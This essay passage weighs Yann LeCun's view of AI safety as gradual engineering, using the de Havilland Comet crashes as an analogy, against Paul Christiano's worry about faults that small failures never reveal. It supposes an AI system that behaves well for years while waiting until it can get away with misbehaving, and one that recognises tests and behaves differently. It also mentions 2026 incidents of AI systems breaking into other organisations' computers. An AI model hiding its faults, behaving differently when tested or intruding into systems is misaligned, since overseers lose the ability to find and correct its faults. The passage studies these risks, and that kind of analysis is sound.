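LeCun expects engineers to encounter failures one at a time, while they are small. He told The Hub that AI safety is "just another engineering problem". He said engineers will start with systems much less intelligent than people, run them in a closed environment where they can turn them off, and gradually make them smarter, rather than switch on a machine one day and find that it is superintelligent. In TIME's *Yann LeCun*, he compared the usual fears to supposing that somebody in 1960 would build the first transatlantic jet and fill it with passengers without testing it. He added that anyone can imagine a jet engine exploding, but designing one that doesn't takes real expertise.

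He also used jet engines to argue that it was too early to work out how to make AI safe. That argument is much weaker now that engineers can study the AI systems that broke into other organisations' computers in 2026, but the argument for gradual engineering does not depend on timing.

The history of jet travel supports him, although the lessons came from fatal crashes. The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, began carrying passengers in 1952. In January 1954 one broke up over the Mediterranean, killing all 35 people on board. The airline grounded its Comets, engineers guessed that a fire was to blame and made changes, and the planes returned to service in March. About two weeks later another Comet broke up, killing 21 people. Investigators then put a whole Comet in a tank of water and raised and lowered the cabin pressure to imitate thousands of flights, until the metal cracked at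 the corner of a window. Manufacturers have since designed airliners with that result in mind.

The tank test worked because a cabin cracks in a tank for the same reason it cracks in the air. The crashes also left the engineers alive and able to correct the design. LeCun's argument depends on the same two conditions holding for AI. Small failures have to resemble the large one closely enough to reveal its cause, and people have to notice them while they can still correct the systems.

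A simple calculation shows how much the resemblance matters. Suppose that each small failure gives people an independent 30 percent chance of finding the fault that would lead to the large one. After ten small failures, the chance that they have missed it is 0.7 to the tenth power, or about 3 percent. But if a system misbehaves only once it is strong enough to get away with it, as in Christiano's scenario, that fault plays no part in the small failures, and repairing them does not help people find it.

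The incidents of 2026 fit LeCun's account fairly well, since the damage was limited and the developers responded. They are less informative about a system that behaves well for years because it is waiting.

Failures are hard to notice in ordinary markets as well. Most corporate frauds never come to light, and a patient who gets an unnecessary filling has no reason to complain. Gottschalk and colleagues could count the bad recommendations only because they knew beforehand that the patient needed no treatment. Developers can test AI systems in the same way, with tasks whose right answers they already know. But the dentists gave their usual advice because they took the test patient for an ordinary one, and an AI system that recognised the test might behave differently.

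Christiano adds that people who deal well with small failures may never see a medium-sized one. They couldn't tell from years without a serious accident whether the engineering was working, as LeCun expects, or whether there was still a fault that small failures don't reveal.

LeCun also trusts people to give up AI if it proves unsafe, as they gave up on nuclear-powered cars. That was easy because nobody depended on those cars, but AI gets harder to give up as people come to rely on it. Christiano also expects countries that hold back on AI to fall behind their rivals economically and militarily.
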